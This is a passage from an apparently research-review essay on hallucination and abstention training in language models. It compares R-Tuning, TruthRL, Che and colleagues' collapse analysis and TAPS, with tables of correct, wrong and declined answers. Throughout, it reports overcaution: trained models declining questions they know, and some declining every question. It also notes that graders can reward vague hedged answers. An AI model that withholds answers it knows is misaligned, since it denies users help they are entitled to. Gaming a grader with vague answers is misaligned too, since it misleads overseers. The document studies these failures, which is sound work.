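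Mixing in altered problems could reduce accuracy if the model can't tell them from intact ones. If 10% of the problems are altered, such a model earns 0.1 on average by abstaining and 0.9p by attempting an answer, where p is its chance of solving an intact problem. Abstaining is better when p is below about 11%, so the model should give up on its hardest solvable problems. If 50% are altered, it should abstain on every problem it isn't certain to solve. A model that recognized every altered problem would lose no accuracy, whatever the proportion. In the experiment, a 50% mix reduced the Llama model's average accuracy from 36% to 25%, while the instruction-tuned Qwen model's stayed at about 50%, so the Qwen model was probably better at recognizing altered problems.

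### Lost knowledge and broken chains of thought

A reasoning model could also give more false answers because training damaged its knowledge or because its chain of thought went wrong. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of training a reasoning model: having it imitate long chains of thought, applying reinforcement learning, or doing the first and then the second. The table gives accuracy before and after this training for some of the models.

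| Method | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Imitation only | Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

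All four models that went through both steps improved on both tests, while most of the others got worse on at least one. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full process reduces hallucination and that either step alone increases it. But they measured only accuracy, which can fall without the model saying anything false, such as when it abstains more or when, as in one chain of thought, it repeats the same sentence until it runs out of space. The study also relied on released models whose training differed in many ways, as the researchers acknowledge.

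Their analysis of wrong answers is more informative about the chains of thought. In DeepMath-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, 17.8% of the wrong SimpleQA answers came with a chain that kept repeating the same flawed idea. In another 4.6%, the final answer contradicted the chain. A distilled model made this second kind of error when it settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of a jazz band and then answered Fred Hager. For a model that went through both steps, the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%. These two kinds of failure leave more than three quarters of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers unexplained.

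Yao and colleagues also report that training with only one step erased the models' internal information about uncertainty. They trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. However, nine of the classifier's ten reported accuracy figures are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores. One is 15.5%, while random guessing would score about 50%. The table probably repeats the wrong numbers, so it is not evidence that the information was lost.

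Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning increases hallucination, but they attribute the increase to the training process itself, which has noisy updates, encourages randomness, and can settle on a wrong solution. These faults could produce false answers even in a model that is willing to abstain.

Little evidence suggests that reasoning models know less. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), thinking before answering improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. The facts didn't need to be worked out, so the model probably stored them but couldn't always retrieve them without thinking first. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes such gains partly to the extra computation and partly to the model writing down related facts first.

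*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 models with thinking on and off. Thinking raised accuracy in 18 of them, by up to 17.3 points. Where accuracy fell, it was mainly because the models declined more questions when thinking, which is the opposite of the AbstentionBench result.

### Does longer reasoning lead to more answers?

Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to generate reasons to answer instead of abstaining. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested this in 14 reasoning models by changing only how long each one reasoned. They told most of the models to answer only when sure.

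On SimpleQA, more reasoning raised the error rate by 9 points in GPT-5, 12 in o3-mini, more than 15 in GPT-5 mini and 25 in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. Accuracy hardly changed in most models. In gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions the model had not answered when it reasoned briefly. It had the same knowledge in both cases, so these errors came from answering more questions.

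Its chains of thought suggest how this happens. In one example, a tentative "maybe in 2005" became "I am fairly sure it's 2005" after the model invented supporting details. With little reasoning, a wrong final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the chain on average. With a lot of reasoning, it appeared 17% of the way through, so most of the extra text came after the model had already produced the wrong answer. (The long chains are several times longer, so the answer doesn't necessarily appear after fewer words.)

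By contrast, more reasoning reduced the error rates of two models, Grok-3 mini by 4.4 points and a distilled Qwen model by more than 12, again mostly because of abstention. Of the errors Grok-3 mini no longer made, 93% became abstentions and 7% became correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more often with a larger reasoning budget because, with a small one, it ran out of space before finishing and output "I don't know".

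Zhao and colleagues also compared six models with reasoning off, or nearly off, to the same models with a modest amount of reasoning. The unanswered column is the remainder after subtracting the correct and wrong answers they report for SimpleQA.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% |
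| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% |

With reasoning on, three models abstained less and three abstained more. GPT-5 answered more questions but made fewer errors, because the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 55% to 26%. In GPT-5 mini, some reasoning halved the error rate, but further reasoning raised it. Because reasoning had opposite effects in different models, it seems unlikely to suppress abstention by itself.

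Results on other kinds of question are also mixed. In AbstentionBench, more reasoning made s1.1 more accurate on answerable questions and either left abstention unchanged or reduced it. OpenAI's o1 abstained most at its default setting on one of three datasets and hardly changed on the other two. *HalluWorld* (2026), which asks models about small artificial worlds, found that GPT-5.5's overall hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every reasoning setting, including none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hallucinated somewhat more with reasoning, mainly on questions about causes, where its rate rose from 19.7% without reasoning to 27.1% at the maximum setting.

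Zhao and colleagues prove that reasoning can't add information about a fact beyond what the model already contains. Reasoning can help a model retrieve a birthday it has stored, but if the model never learned the birthday, more reasoning can only lead to a guess or an abstention.

### The reward or the training data?

Most of the loss of abstention on *unanswerable* questions seems to depend on the training data. Tsvilodub and colleagues further trained four reasoning models with reinforcement learning on a set of questions, about 60% of which were unanswerable. When the reward depended only on correctness, and abstaining counted as correct for unanswerable questions, abstention improved and accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about 2 points. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also reports better abstention from this kind of training. Reinforcement learning can therefore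 improve or weaken abstention, depending on whether the training data includes any questions where abstaining is correct.

The data probably also matter when a model learns to reason by imitation. If nearly every chain of thought it copies ends in an answer, the model will learn to end its own with one. This would explain how AbstentionBench's two reasoning models could come to abstain so much less without being trained on a reward. Nobody has tested this by changing only how the copied chains of thought end.

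Reasoning models seem to abstain less mainly because they answer even when they detect that information is missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that these models typically identify the missing information within the first quarter of the reasoning chain, then continue anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that further training with ordinary reinforcement learning improved both detection and abstention, but the models still detected missing information more often than they abstained because of it.

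Questions about *forgotten facts* do have answers, so adding unanswerable problems to the training set doesn't change the reward for a question about, say, a forgotten birthday, which still favours guessing. The reward is the more likely cause of reduced abstention on these questions. In *KARL* (2026), training a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise made it more accurate but eliminated abstention. Such a reward could explain o3's extra answers on PersonQA, but this evidence is only suggestive because we don't know what reward o3 was trained with.

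## How much helpfulness does training a model to abstain cost?

Training a model to abstain can make it lose almost none of its correct answers or all of them, depending on the method used to choose which questions it should decline. The model may also give vaguer answers, such as a decade instead of a year, or get worse at unrelated tasks such as mathematics or writing. Most studies count only correct answers, errors and abstentions on short factual questions, so the evidence on lost answers is much better than the evidence on vagueness or damage to other abilities.

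### Labelling questions "I don't know"

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Researchers first ask the model a set of training questions and check its answers. The example response is a correct answer for each question the model did well enough on, and "I don't know" for the rest.

Three early studies defined "well enough" differently. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao et al., 2023) asked each question once and checked whether the answer was right. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern et al., 2023) asked ten times, and its simplest method counted a question as known if at least one answer was right. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun et al., 2024) also asked ten times but required all ten answers to be right. Answering after one success in ten makes sense only if the error penalty L is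 at most about 1/9, while requiring ten in ten makes sense only if L is above 9.

The main version of R-Tuning keeps the right answer in every training example and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it, so the model doesn't learn to abstain. Only a variant, R-Tuning-R, replaces the answer with a phrase such as "It is not known". The two later studies below that compare against R-Tuning use something close to this variant.

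### How many correct answers were lost?

After R-Tuning-R training, LLaMA-13B declined to answer 17% of the questions it had previously got right on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions. Zhang and colleagues don't report this figure, but it can be calculated from their results. The original model answered 41.5% of all questions correctly. The trained model answered 44.0% of the questions, and the original had been right on 78.5% of those, or 34.5% of all questions. The remaining 7 percentage points are questions that the original got right and the trained model declined to answer.

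The same calculation gives much larger losses elsewhere:

| Model and test | Original accuracy | Answer rate after training | Share of correct answers now withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel, same topics as training | 41.5% | 44.0% | 17% |
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel, new topics | 34.5% | 30.2% | 40% |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU, same subjects as training | 41.4% | 42.5% | 43% |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU, new subjects | 47.6% | 48.3% | 37% |
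| LLaMA-7B, MMLU, same subjects as training | 26.8% | 9.6% | 85% |

The MMLU figures overstate the loss of knowledge because MMLU is a four-option multiple-choice exam, on which random guessing would score about 25%. The smaller model's 26.8% is barely better than that, so most of the correct answers it withheld were probably lucky guesses.

Yang and colleagues measured how often a model trained to abstain declines questions that it answered correctly before the training. They call this rate the over-conservativeness score. They trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and the score on other TriviaQA questions was between 10% and 16%, depending on the training method. The most cautious method, which sampled ten answers to each question and turned each wrong one into a separate "I don't know" example, scored 16% on TriviaQA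 and 24% on a set of questions from Google searches.

The original model got 73.7% of the TriviaQA questions right, so abstaining at random would remove almost three correct answers for every error. The most cautious method cut correct answers by about 12 percentage points and errors by at most 18. Telling the original model that it could decline cut each by about 9 points. Both did much better than random abstention, and the trained model's abstentions were better targeted than those from prompting alone.

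Helpfulness fell much more in Cheng and colleagues' study of their Idk-SFT method than in *Alignment for Honesty*. Their model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, knew 45.1% of the TriviaQA test questions, where knowing a question means answering it correctly ten times out of ten. After training, it declined 43% of the questions it knew, or 19.2% of all questions. These should be the last questions a model gives up. The study also counts declining a question as correct behaviour if the model had been right nine times out of ten, so the full loss was larger still.

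A second round of training recovered much of this loss. Cheng and colleagues trained the model on pairs of responses to the same question, marking the correct answer as better than "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" as better than a wrong answer for unknown ones. Ordinary fine-tuning alone had included no examples of declining to answer when the model shouldn't. Correct answers rose from 28.6% to 39.3% of all questions, while justified abstentions fell from 46.2% to 38.6%.

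### Why the labels go stale

"I don't know" labels are based on what the model gets wrong before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can change what it gets right. LLaMA-13B answered 41.5% of the ParaRel questions correctly before training, so a labeller would mark roughly 58% of similar questions "I don't know". Ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers raised its accuracy to 66.5%, so the model learned to answer at least 25 of every 100 questions that it had first got wrong. R-Tuning-R teaches the model to decline questions like these. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it lowered both the share of questions answered correctly and the share answered wrongly by 28 points, so it is better only if an error does slightly more harm than a correct answer does good.

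Some training labels are wrong. The strict standard of Cheng and colleagues marks a question as known only if the model answers it correctly ten times out of ten. A question that the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly would fail that test about 40% of the time and be marked as unknown. The model can't learn to tell such questions apart from similar ones marked as known, because they differ only by chance, and it may learn to decline some of both.

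Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on labels based on what two other models, Mistral and Baichuan, could answer. The share of all questions that Llama 2 declined despite knowing the answer rose from 19.2% with its own labels to 27.7% with Mistral's and 36.4% with Baichuan's. With Baichuan's labels, it declined 81% of the questions it knew. The mismatch doesn't explain the whole increase, because the other models' labels also contained more "I don't know" examples, which by itself makes a model decline more.

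### Rewarding abstention with TruthRL

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels because it rewards responses the model generates during training, so the reward depends on what the model can do at that point. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a *ternary reward* of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This is the penalty rule with L = 1 and a threshold of 50%.

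Under GRPO, which TruthRL uses, an abstention never scores above its group's average if the reward depends only on correctness, but it can with the ternary reward (1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention, −1 for a wrong answer). In a group of four wrong answers and four abstentions, the average is −0.5, so the abstentions score half a point above it and the wrong answers half a point below. If one of the four answers is right, the average is −0.25 and the abstentions are still above it. Abstentions fall below the average only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, which corresponds to a 50% confidence threshold for answering.

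Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. They compared TruthRL with the same training under a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *With retrieved pages* | | | |
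| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Correctness-only reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| *Without retrieved pages* | | | |
| Before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Correctness-only reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

With retrieved pages, TruthRL's rate of correct answers was 3.7 points lower than the correctness-only model's, and its error rate was 20.1 points lower. TruthRL is the better choice if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.18 times the reward for a correct answer. It also answered more questions correctly than the model did before training, so whether abstention training reduced correct answers depends on the baseline. The correctness-only model is the fairer baseline because it shows what the same amount of training could have achieved.

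The model lost a larger share of its correct answers on harder questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, Qwen2.5 7B without retrieved pages got 13.2% right under the correctness-only reward and 3.6% under TruthRL, a drop of almost three quarters. Its errors also fell, from 84.8% to 5.3%.

Wei and colleagues also trained a version of R-Tuning on the same data. Averaged over the four question sets, without retrieved pages, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 32.1% to 19.9% and its error rate from 53.1% to 33.5%. The share of attempted answers that were wrong stayed at about 62%, so R-Tuning did no better than withholding answers at random. TruthRL cut that share to 40% and lost only about one point of accuracy. On the Qwen model, R-Tuning cut that share from 73% to 54%, and TruthRL cut it to 41%.

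TruthRL performed worse when its reward used fixed labels for questions the model couldn't answer. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, labeled the question unknown if none was right, and gave +1 for abstaining on unknown questions. On CRAG with retrieved pages, accuracy minus error rate fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the labels staying the same while the model's knowledge changed.

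### Changing the reward for an abstention

If an abstention earns r, a correct answer 1 and an error −1, answering is better when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r on CRAG with retrieved pages:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
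| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 points of errors and only 1.1 points of correct answers. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 removed 3.6 points of errors and 6.1 of correct answers. Of the answers withheld in this second step, 63% would have been right, as one would expect if the model's confidence threshold for answering rose from 50% to 75%. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 works best, but they judge this by accuracy minus error rate, which also values an abstention at 0. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

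Weaker models can be far more sensitive. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". Before training, and without the extra option, Granite 2B got 47% right and Qwen3 4B got 68%. Each cell gives correct answers, errors and abstentions after training, in percent:

| Reward for abstaining | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
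|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. But Granite's increase in abstention is much too large to be noise. It abstained on 78% of the questions with TruthRL's reward of 0 for abstaining, and on all of them with a reward of 0.3.

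With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite would have scored higher by answering some questions than it did by abstaining on all of them. When trained with a reward of 0, it answered 21 of every 100 questions and got 15 right. Those answers earned an average of (15 − 6)/21 = 0.43 each, more than the 0.3 for abstaining.

Granite had the opposite problem on open-ended mathematics questions, which it almost never declined. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces, so with a reward of −0.25 Granite never learned to abstain, and it finished with 66% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning it before reinforcement learning on examples in which some of the answers were replaced by "I don't know". When they picked those examples at random, the model finished with 35% right, 26% wrong and 39% declined. They describe this as halving the errors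 for a loss of about 10 points of accuracy, which is true compared with the original model. Compared with plain reinforcement learning, errors fell by 8 points and correct answers fell by 31.

Replacing the answers that the model actually got wrong with "I don't know", as R-Tuning does, worked even less well. Accuracy was 21% and the error rate 34%, so all the abstentions replaced correct answers. Jha and colleagues suspect that too many of the training examples were "I don't know", about 60% compared with 30% when answers were replaced at random. Later training did not restore the model's performance.

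### When training makes a model abstain on everything

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can drive a model to decline questions that it would do better to answer. A rational agent that knows its chance of being right would answer exactly when that chance is above the confidence threshold. Training instead changes the model's policy in many small steps, each in the direction that raises reward from the current policy, and these steps can lead to a policy that is hard to reverse with further training.

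Let g be the probability that the model answers a question. The model sets g through an internal score v, where g = 1/(1 + e^−v), so a higher score means a more likely answer. Two forces act on v during training. One comes from the reward. The other comes from a penalty for drifting away from the original model (the *KL penalty*), which developers usually add to keep training stable. Che and colleagues show that

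push from the reward = g(1 − g) × [p − L(1 − p)]

pull towards the original model = g(1 − g) × β(v₀ − v),

where v₀ is the original model's score and β is the strength of the penalty. The term in square brackets is the average reward for answering.

The reward for answering correctly and the pull back to the original model are both scaled by g(1 − g), where g is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.00002 when it answers once in 50,000 attempts. Once the model almost never answers, the reward therefore has almost no effect. The pull back to the original model weakens by the same factor, although developers rely on it to prevent this kind of drift.

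This would do no harm if each question had its own score. The reward would then lower v on questions the model can't answer and raise it on those it can, and Che and colleagues prove that the result approaches the rational rule as the KL penalty gets weaker. The harm arises when questions share the parameters that determine the score. In Che and colleagues' main experiment, L is 4.5, so the threshold is 82%. About 80% of the training questions are hard, with a success rate of 15–35%, and the other 20% are easy, with a success rate of at least 90%. Taking 25% and 95% as typical values, answering a hard question earns −3.1 on average and answering an easy one earns 0.7. The hard questions are more numerous and each has a stronger effect, so they lower the shared score for all questions, and the model stops answering the easy ones by the time it has stopped answering the hard ones.

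A developer who watched only the average reward would see steady progress, because with these numbers it would rise from about −2.4 when the model answers everything to 0 when it answers nothing. The best policy, answering only the easy questions, would average just 0.15.

The collapse in their analysis has three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The questions share a limited confidence signal, so that pushing one down also pushes down others.
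- Abstaining is a choice that the model makes during training.

Removing any one of these prevents it. A KL penalty that measures the drift in the opposite direction would also keep the model answering at least occasionally.

### The experiments with Qwen models

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using questions from the TriviaQA and PopQA datasets. They restricted the first token of each response to two symbols, one for answering and one for declining, so they could directly read the probability that the model would answer.

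The researchers tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. In the 1.5B model, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and was no higher than 0.00002 by step 8,000. All three training runs gave the same result. The model hadn't lost the answers, though. When they forced it to answer, with 256 attempts per question, it was right 94–97% of the time throughout.

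A control experiment shows that the hard questions caused the collapse. When the researchers removed the reward signal from those questions and changed nothing else, including the KL penalty, the median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. At the end of training, the push from the reward was zero in the collapsed models, compared with 108 in the control. The pull back in the collapsed models was below one billionth.

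The 7B model also collapsed, even though it started out more cautious, answering only about half of the questions it could have. Its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps and then recovered, ending with a median of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. Che and colleagues had predicted that recovery was possible but would come late. They ran this model only once, and few developers would continue a run for thousands of steps after the model had stopped answering.

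GRPO can distort the penalty too, because it divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer ends up 2.65 standard deviations below the average whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5. A single correct answer would end up 2.65 above it. When answers are rare, the algorithm therefore behaves as if L were 1 and the threshold 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, it would push the model to answer questions with a success rate between 50% and 82%, even though abstaining on them would earn a higher expected reward. The 1.5B and 7B experiments used a different algorithm without this division, so the division can't have caused their collapse.

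### Taking abstention out of training

The repair that Che and colleagues propose removes the third condition. The model answers every question during training and also produces a confidence c between 0 and 1. Abstention comes in only after training, when the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below the threshold. The reward is

α × y + 1 − (y − c)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which is best on average when c equals the true chance of being right. Since the model always reports a confidence, there is no probability of reporting that could fall to zero and silence the training signal.

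The first term is needed because the Brier score alone can reward a model for becoming less accurate. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average. If it were right only 10% of the time and reported 10% confidence, it would score 0.91, because its failures would be easier to predict. Che and colleagues prove that higher accuracy earns a higher reward for any α above 1. They used 2, which changes the two averages to 1.39 and 1.11.

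On the same mix of questions, this training had the opposite effect on the 1.5B model. The share of easy questions on which its confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, which still left about one in five unanswered. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model cleared the threshold on 98% of easy questions in a single run. For both models, a small classifier estimated confidence from the model's internal activity. It is unknown whether the training would work if the model had to state its confidence in words.

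### Why didn't TruthRL collapse?

TruthRL also treats abstention as a choice during training, yet its models kept answering. Che and colleagues offer two reasons. TruthRL sets L to 1, so GRPO's distortion of the penalty makes no difference. Its models may also lose no points by answering every training question, which come with retrieved pages.

The CRAG results partly support the second reason. With retrieved pages, the untrained Llama model was right more often than wrong, so answering earned more than abstaining. Without the pages, even the correctness-only model was wrong on 57% of the questions. If the training questions were about as hard, answering all of them lost an average of 0.14 points per question, yet TruthRL still answered 55% of the test questions. The average loss in the experiment by Che and colleagues was about 2.4 points, so TruthRL's incentive to abstain would have been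 much weaker. TruthRL's models also write their abstentions as ordinary text, a setting that Che and colleagues haven't tested.

One version of TruthRL did collapse, abstaining on 96% of the questions and getting none right, when Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded the answers with a rule-based checker. A rigid checker rejects correct answers worded differently from the reference. Answering would therefore have been rewarded much less often than it should have been during training, which would probably have been enough to meet the first condition. So a grader that is too strict can cause over-abstention even when the penalty is reasonable.

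The first condition may be common. Che and colleagues note that at least 33 of the 36 or more models on AA-Omniscience had a negative score at L = 1. They argue that training such a model with this penalty on similar questions would at first push it towards abstaining. Their argument depends on the models declining questions according to a sharp confidence threshold, which nobody has shown for most of them.

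### Vaguer answers and lost abilities

Four of these six studies tested only the kind of questions used in training and similar factual questions, and only Yang and colleagues rated general helpfulness.

| Study | Measure of lost answers | Test of other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | Answer rate and accuracy | None |
| Alignment for Honesty | Previously correct answers declined | Helpfulness ratings |
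| Idk-SFT | Known questions declined | None |
| TruthRL | Correct, wrong and declined | School mathematics |
| Rewarding Intellectual Humility | Correct, wrong and declined | None |
| Che and colleagues | Probability of answering, accuracy when forced | None |

Yang and colleagues gave their models requests such as summarizing a text or writing a story, and two language models rated the responses from 1 to 10. GPT-4's average rating was 8.62 for the original model and 8.56 for the most cautious trained one, and the other grader's average fell from 5.56 to 5.52. Abstention training therefore did little harm to ordinary writing tasks. But these requests have no single right answer to withhold, so the ratings don't reflect the 16% of correct TriviaQA answers that the most cautious model withheld.

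The mathematics test in the TruthRL study gave much worse results for some methods. All the models had trained on CRAG's factual questions and then took GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Imitating short answers | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| Imitating its own reasoning | 79.5% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
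| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

The damage from R-Tuning looks like extreme over-abstention, but probably comes mostly from training on short answers. Training on short answers with no "I don't know" examples reduced accuracy to 16.3%, perhaps because the model stopped working through the problems. The method in the fourth row included "I don't know" examples, but its examples also contained the model's own reasoning, and it lost only 3.5 points. A model that can no longer solve most problems is right to decline them, so R-Tuning's 91% may combine a real loss of ability with some needless caution. Forcing the model to answer, as Che and colleagues did, would separate the two.

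None of the six studies measured vagueness directly. Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues mostly checked whether the reference answer appeared somewhere in the response, so "probably 1912, though I can't be certain" would count the same as "1912", while "the early twentieth century" would count as an error. How a grader treats such responses matters even more when it also supplies the training reward, because training that penalizes errors encourages vague answers if they get the same reward as precise ones. Che and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees weaken when a grader gives credit for hedged text.

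## Can a model make fewer errors without answering less?

A model can make fewer errors at the same answer rate by getting more answers right or by getting better at withholding the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues separated these two effects and found that the improvement from TruthRL, which rewards abstaining more than answering wrongly, came mainly from getting more answers right.

### Answering ability and distinguishing ability

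Take a model that answers every question and gets a share r₀ of them wrong. Training then changes some of its answers, and the model withholds others until its answer rate is c. Its risk is now

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

G_ans, the *answering ability*, is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected divided by the number of questions still answered. G_dis, the *distinguishing ability*, is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong.

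Suppose the original model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. There are many ways to turn it into the invented Model B, with 50 right, 10 wrong and 40 withheld. Here are two:

- Leave the answers alone and withhold 40, of which 30 are wrong. Distinguishing ability is 75% and answering ability is zero.
- Correct 6 wrong answers and withhold 40 questions, of which 24 were originally wrong. Distinguishing ability is only 60%, but answering ability is 6/60, or 10%.

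Both give a risk of 16.7%. Withholding 40 answers at random would give a distinguishing ability of only 40%, the original error rate.

Zhang and colleagues used this formula to compare TruthRL with *selective answering*, in which the original model answers everything and a separate program withholds the lowest-confidence answers. They set the program's threshold so that both methods answered the same share of questions. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, without web search.

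The result depended on the confidence signal. When the program used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, distinguishing ability averaged 59.5%. That is hardly better than chance, since the published risks imply that the original models got roughly 55% of the questions wrong. Another signal, *semantic entropy*, samples ten more answers, groups those with the same meaning, and gives low confidence when the answers fall into many groups. With it, distinguishing ability rose to 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL.

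So TruthRL was no better than a good confidence signal at choosing which answers to withhold. It still had a lower risk because its answering ability averaged 5.1%. Selective answering scores zero on that measure because it never changes an answer.

### Train for accuracy, then withhold answers

If abstention training helps mostly by improving the answers, a developer could train for accuracy alone and decide afterwards which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues call this *Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select*, or TAPS. The training reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. A reward like this normally eliminates abstention, but here a separate program decides which answers to withhold. This setup also rules out the collapse that Che and colleagues described.

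Zhang and colleagues tried four confidence signals, which have different costs:

| Signal | How it works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | Asks the model whether its answer is true | One more query and token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy | Checks whether repeated answers agree in meaning | Ten more answers and many comparisons |
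| Probe | Predicts correctness from internal activity | Access to the model's internals and answers labelled right or wrong |

With the probe, TAPS had a mean risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at the same answer rates, and its risk was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. This lead is small, since a fair coin would give at least 17 heads in 27 tosses about one time in eight. The comparisons also aren't independent, because they cover only nine pairs of model and dataset, each with three versions of TruthRL. The lead comes entirely from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, on which TAPS's risk was 5.1 points lower; on the other two models, its risk was 0.3 points higher.

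Accuracy training has a much clearer effect. Zhang and colleagues compared selective answering before and after this training, using the same confidence signal and answer rate. Risk fell in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.6 points on average. For example, when Qwen3-8B answered 78% of the TriviaQA questions, its risk with the probe fell from 18.1% to 14.2%. On 1,000 questions, that is about 30 fewer errors for the same number of answers. The training and test questions were different but came from the same datasets, so the training probably helped the models recall facts more than it taught them new ones.

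As a side effect, accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, especially in Llama 3.1. A probe refitted after training worked about as well as before. A developer who uses a probe therefore needs newly labelled answers after each round of training, though the fitted probe adds almost no delay.

TAPS also lets one trained model work at many answer rates, because changing the threshold requires no retraining. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the answer rates stayed within 5 points of each other in eight of nine settings. The same three rewards moved the answer rate by 18 points in TruthRL's own CRAG experiment, so how much control the reward gives may depend on the questions. Nobody has yet shown that the results hold for much larger models or for long answers.

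### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can also learn to state a confidence in words, which a user can read without access to the model's internals. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason, give an answer and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which Che and colleagues later used in a similar reward.

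Suppose the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
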